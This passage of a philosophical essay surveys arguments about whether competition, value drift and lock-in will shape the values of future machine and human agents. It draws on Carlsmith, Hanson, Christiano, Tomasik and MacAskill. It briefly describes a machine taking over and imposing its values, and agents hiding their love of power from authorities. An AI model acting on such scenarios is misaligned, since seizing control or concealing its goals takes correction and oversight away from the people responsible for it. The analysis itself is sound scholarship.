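In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai doubts that people could copy a superhuman strategy even with a machine to help them. A machine that acts on its owner's present wishes will also act on her mistakes, and she may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to want it. Christiano answers that she could give a broader instruction, such as to acquire influence for her and make sure that she stays in control of it. The machine would then follow what she would want on reflection rather than her own idea of how to get rich.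 But it would have to judge correctly what she would want, a task her rival's machine would not have.

### Values that cost something to hold

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could still lose if people had learned to make machines pursue whatever values they choose. He distinguishes labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they love. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with machine labour. But human values could still compete if they directed the machines' labour, as the parents' love directs the guard's.

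Competition can leave every competitor worse off. If several parties race to settle the universe, they may use up huge amounts of resources to get ahead, though all would have preferred to go more slowly. Arms races are similar. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these losses, because everyone has a reason to agree to stop and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

He is more worried about values that put their holders at a disadvantage even without such waste. His extreme example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. (He came to regret the name because it makes them sound like pests.) They might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. The librarian can't copy this strategy because it would have nothing left to build libraries with, and even a machine that wants only paperclips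 would refuse to waste a galaxy. Neither can persuade the locusts that everyone would be better off not burning the galaxy, because the locusts want to burn it.

How much the locusts would gain depends on whether they and the librarian are heading for the same galaxies. If they are, the locusts always arrive first and may take every galaxy. If the two set off in opposite directions and each can hold what it reaches, the locusts get only about 1 per cent further in the same time.

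Carlsmith also gives more familiar examples, such as agents that refuse to lie or steal and agents that refuse to use methods that cause suffering. An agent that has to protect frail human beings can't take the same risks as one that doesn't. Someone who stops to think about what is good may also lose to someone who doesn't.

He concedes that he has made his case easier by choosing the rival. With so many possible values, it would be surprising if none had an advantage over ours, but the ones that do may never arise. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But the danger doesn't depend on a perfect locust. If an agent that wanted power as a means comes to want it for its own sake, it may compete slightly better than before, so there could be steady pressure towards somewhat locust-like values.

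A world of locusts might not be entirely worthless. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and they would be conscious if every sufficiently intelligent and self-aware mind is. Cooperation might survive because it is useful. Carlsmith is more doubtful that beauty would survive, or kindness to those too weak to repay it. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

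### The danger in controlling competition

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks he overestimates the threat from locusts, because if galaxies are easier to defend than to conquer, locusts can consume what they reach first but can't take what others already hold. The commenter puts the chance of this at about 80 per cent, and concludes that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. This estimate seems to assume that locusts would take nearly everything if attack had the advantage and very little if defence did, but the outcome could easily be somewhere in between.

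The commenter still wants protection in case attack has the advantage, and adds two other dangers. Even an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything by setting off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different physical state, unless someone was watching everywhere. A race to launch space probes could also favour agents that don't stop to reflect. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about the outcome of wars in space.

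To restrain locusts, someone would have to forbid creating agents with such values, or limit how fast anyone can reproduce, settle space or build weapons. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that they would overthrow him. The controllers would need great foresight, since new competitors could arise inside their own institutions. They might become tyrants or simply be incompetent, and they might end learning and experiment along with the competition. People who favour strong control usually have their preferred version in mind, but they may get a different one.

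An audience member suggested allowing every kind of value except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if the dangerous values formed a narrow group. But if agents can be locust-like to different degrees, the authorities would have to decide how much love of power was too much, and an agent could hide how much it had. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least for locusts, and that we should face how frightening this is.

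### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson, who defended evolutionary ethics against Moore's objection, thinks the drawbacks of such control are too great. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he calls the alternative one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. People now have a jumble of habits and desires that led their ancestors to reproduce, but with enough further evolution, he expects our descendants to know, directly and abstractly, that they simply value having more descendants. An agent that understood this aim could work out how to achieve it in new surroundings where its ancestors' habits might fail.

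Hanson thinks this will happen whether our descendants are biological or artificial, and under almost any government. For instance, if a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those good at gaining influence over it.

Hanson also warns against assuming that a value is winning because it is spreading now. Suppose a man devotes his life to making the world more purple, and succeeds, but has few children or pupils. The colour will probably decline once there are fewer people like him to promote it. Similarly, if someone gives up long-term influence to build a useful bridge, the world gains a bridge but may have fewer people in future who are inclined to build them. Hanson asks whether civilization is better off as a result.

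Hanson's forecast resembles the earlier argument about the librarian, since both imply that successful agents will act for a long time as if they wanted only to expand. The two differ on whether agents could keep some other value in reserve. Hanson allows that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in one of them, reproducing as much as possible might also serve other values we care about. But he thinks the conditions for this would be hard to maintain.

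An agent that wants descendants also needs some idea of what counts as its descendant, and different agents could have different ideas. A commenter on one of Hanson's posts points out that you wouldn't be happy to have a million children if they were mindless frogs. Selection would limit these ideas, because an agent that counted only perfect copies of itself would have to forgo many useful changes. But agents that cared whether their successors were honest, for example, might survive selection if honesty didn't put them at too great a disadvantage.

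In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changes his mind. He still thinks an agent should know, somewhere inside itself, that it wants long-term evolutionary impact. But he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who presents the agent to others. The press secretary would do better to declare values that make a good impression and show which allies the agent supports. Agents who want different allies would therefore declare different values. Hanson now expects the values of highly evolved descendants to seem less remote from ours.

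A declared value might then last for a very long time without anyone acting on it. But Hanson notes that the more closely others can observe an agent's decisions, the less it can depart from its declared values without seeming hypocritical. If agents could inspect each other's goals, as Miller and colleagues imagine, an agent might have to adopt a value sincerely to get the benefit of declaring it.

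### Drift and lock-in

Whether competition goes on shaping values depends partly on how well agents can pass their own values to their successors. For machines, there are at least three possibilities:

- *Takeover.* One machine improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. It settles on a set of values and then shapes the future to suit them.
- *Perfect delegation.* Many machines improve together, and each can build successors that share its values exactly. How much influence each value has at the start then largely determines how much it has later.
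- *Continuing competition.* Many machines improve together, but their successors' values differ somewhat from their own. Values go on changing, partly at random and partly because some of them help their holders to compete.

Copying values accurately may slow a lineage's growth. Suppose a careful lineage of machines checks the values of every successor, so that it never loses the original value but grows by only 9 per cent a period. A careless lineage skips the checks and grows by 10 per cent, but 2 per cent of its members lose the value each period. The number of careless machines that still have the value is then multiplied by 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078 each period, which is less than the careful lineage's 1.09, so the checks help the value to spread. If only 0.5 per cent lost it, the factor would be 1.10 × 0.995 = 1.0945, and the value would spread faster without the checks.

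In both cases, the careless lineage as a whole outgrows the careful one, provided that the machines with new values grow as fast as the rest. An agent that accepts successors with any values therefore has an advantage over one that insists on successors like itself. Carlsmith mentions this as another way that copying a rival's strategy could fail, since agents that don't mind drift save the resources that others use to prevent it. It also counts against the selection claim, because the lineage that tries harder to preserve its values grows more slowly.

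Tomasik gives several reasons to expect that preserving goals will be hard. A society of machines, like a modern economy, might have no single set of goals that anyone could write down and protect, because its behavior would depend on many parts with different aims. Goals are also easier to edit in software than in a brain, so machines' goals might change faster than ours have unless someone protects them.

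A machine that improves itself must also keep its goals intact each time it changes itself. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that if each change has an independent chance of failure, a billion changes are practically certain to include one. Even if that chance were one in a million, the machine would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through its first million changes safely. Yudkowsky concludes that the machine must prove each change correct before making it, but Tomasik doubts that this is feasible for machines whose learning is hard to interpret.

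Tomasik also gives reasons why preservation might succeed. A central government could edit rebellious impulses out of machines and watch constantly for new ones. Goals might also be more likely to become fixed than unfixed. He compares them to a golf ball that rolls around until it drops into a hole and stays there unless something knocks it out. Overall, he leans towards thinking preservation will be hard. Even if it happens, he expects so much drift beforehand that the values that last may be almost completely alien to us.

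Lock-in, where one set of values is protected from change for a very long time, would end the competition. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make very stable institutions feasible. Such an institution would have to preserve information about what its founders wanted, carry out their intentions and prevent disruption. The paper also discusses reasons past institutions didn't last, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. Software doesn't age, so machines could remove at least one of these causes. Whether such institutions are likely or desirable is a separate question.

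According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel's definition of lock-in involves a singleton whose values don't change, while a broader one covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. If locusts competed forever and nobody could stop them, the world would be locked in under the broader definition but not under Riedel's. Tomasik's golf ball could therefore come to rest in endless competition as well as under a single set of values.

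In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. A post introducing the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists several of these, including machine-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. MacAskill isn't confident that such things will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough that influencing how they turn out would be very valuable.

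A group could come to rule permanently without planning to from the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for twenty years. If they use that time to develop a way to secure it for a hundred, and then use the hundred years to find a way to secure it for even longer, they may never have to give it up.

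Such forecasts remain speculative. *Weak point in "most important century"*, from the blog Cold Takes, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in the blog's own argument that this century could shape the very distant future. Hanson has a different objection. He thinks a strong government covering the whole civilization could greatly slow evolution, but that a society that held on to its old values in a changing universe would risk gradual decay and would be vulnerable if it ever met aliens that had continued to compete.

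The possibility of lock-in gives some support to the selection claim. People who want their values to last forever need to succeed only once at locking them in, whereas people who are content for their values to change will probably not try. But wanting lock-in wouldn't be enough. The careful lineage of machines might have fallen far behind by the time anyone knew how to lock values in, and the winner could be a government that had set out only to survive the next twenty years.

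### Bargaining instead of conquest

Agents with different values don't have to compete until only one is left. Suppose the librarian holds 60 per cent of all resources, and a gardener who wants forests holds the other 40. A war would destroy 30 per cent of everything and give the rest to the winner, and each side's chance of winning equals its share. The librarian can then expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 per cent of the original resources from a war, and the gardener 0.4 × 70 = 28 per cent. Both would do better by keeping what they have. Any division that gives the librarian between 42 and 72 per cent is better for both than war.

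They might do better still by trading, for example by swapping some of the librarian's fertile planets for the gardener's barren ones. They could also agree to pursue a mixture of their values, like the paperclip and thumbtack machines in Miller and colleagues' story. Christiano expects that groups with different values will eventually come close to outcomes they can't all improve on, since otherwise there would be some change that everyone preferred. He adds that this isn't certain, because bargaining can fail.

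Peaceful trade can still change which values have influence. An agent that cares only about the next hundred years could sell everything it would own after that to an agent that cares about the next million. The impatient agent would have more to spend now, and the patient agent would eventually own everything. Both would gain by their own standards, but the impatient agent's values would have no influence after the first hundred years.

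Threats are a more serious problem. Christiano imagines a world where 99 per cent of agents hold one value and 1 per cent hold another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy, and if it gives in, the minority's influence will grow from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The majority could adopt a policy of never giving in, which would make the threat pointless if the minority knew about the policy. But if the minority had already committed to carrying out its threat, or didn't believe the majority, both might lose everything. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but says it could be a big deal.

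A bargain can also satisfy everyone who makes it and still produce a disappointing world. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes MacAskill's argument that the best possible future is a very narrow target, which people would have to aim at deliberately and may well miss. If so, dividing the universe fairly between the librarian and the gardener may leave out something valuable that neither of them cares about.

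Locusts are harder to bargain with, but a bargain may still be possible. Carlsmith is right that they won't agree to stop burning galaxies. They might accept a border, though, if a war would slow them down more than the border would. Their neighbours would have to be able to defend themselves, so the hope of a bargain depends on much the same facts as the commenter's confidence in defence. A bargain is also less likely if locusts enjoy building weapons, as Carlsmith supposes they do.

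Any such agreement would have to bind successors who might not share its makers' values. If the gardener's descendants came to love conquest, they would have no reason of their own to keep a promise about forests. Institutions as stable as those Finnveden and colleagues describe could enforce a treaty between many value systems instead of imposing a single value system. They would need enough power to stop anyone who broke the treaty, so they would carry some of the dangers that worry Carlsmith. But they would have to control only borders and weapons, and could leave people free to change their minds about everything else.
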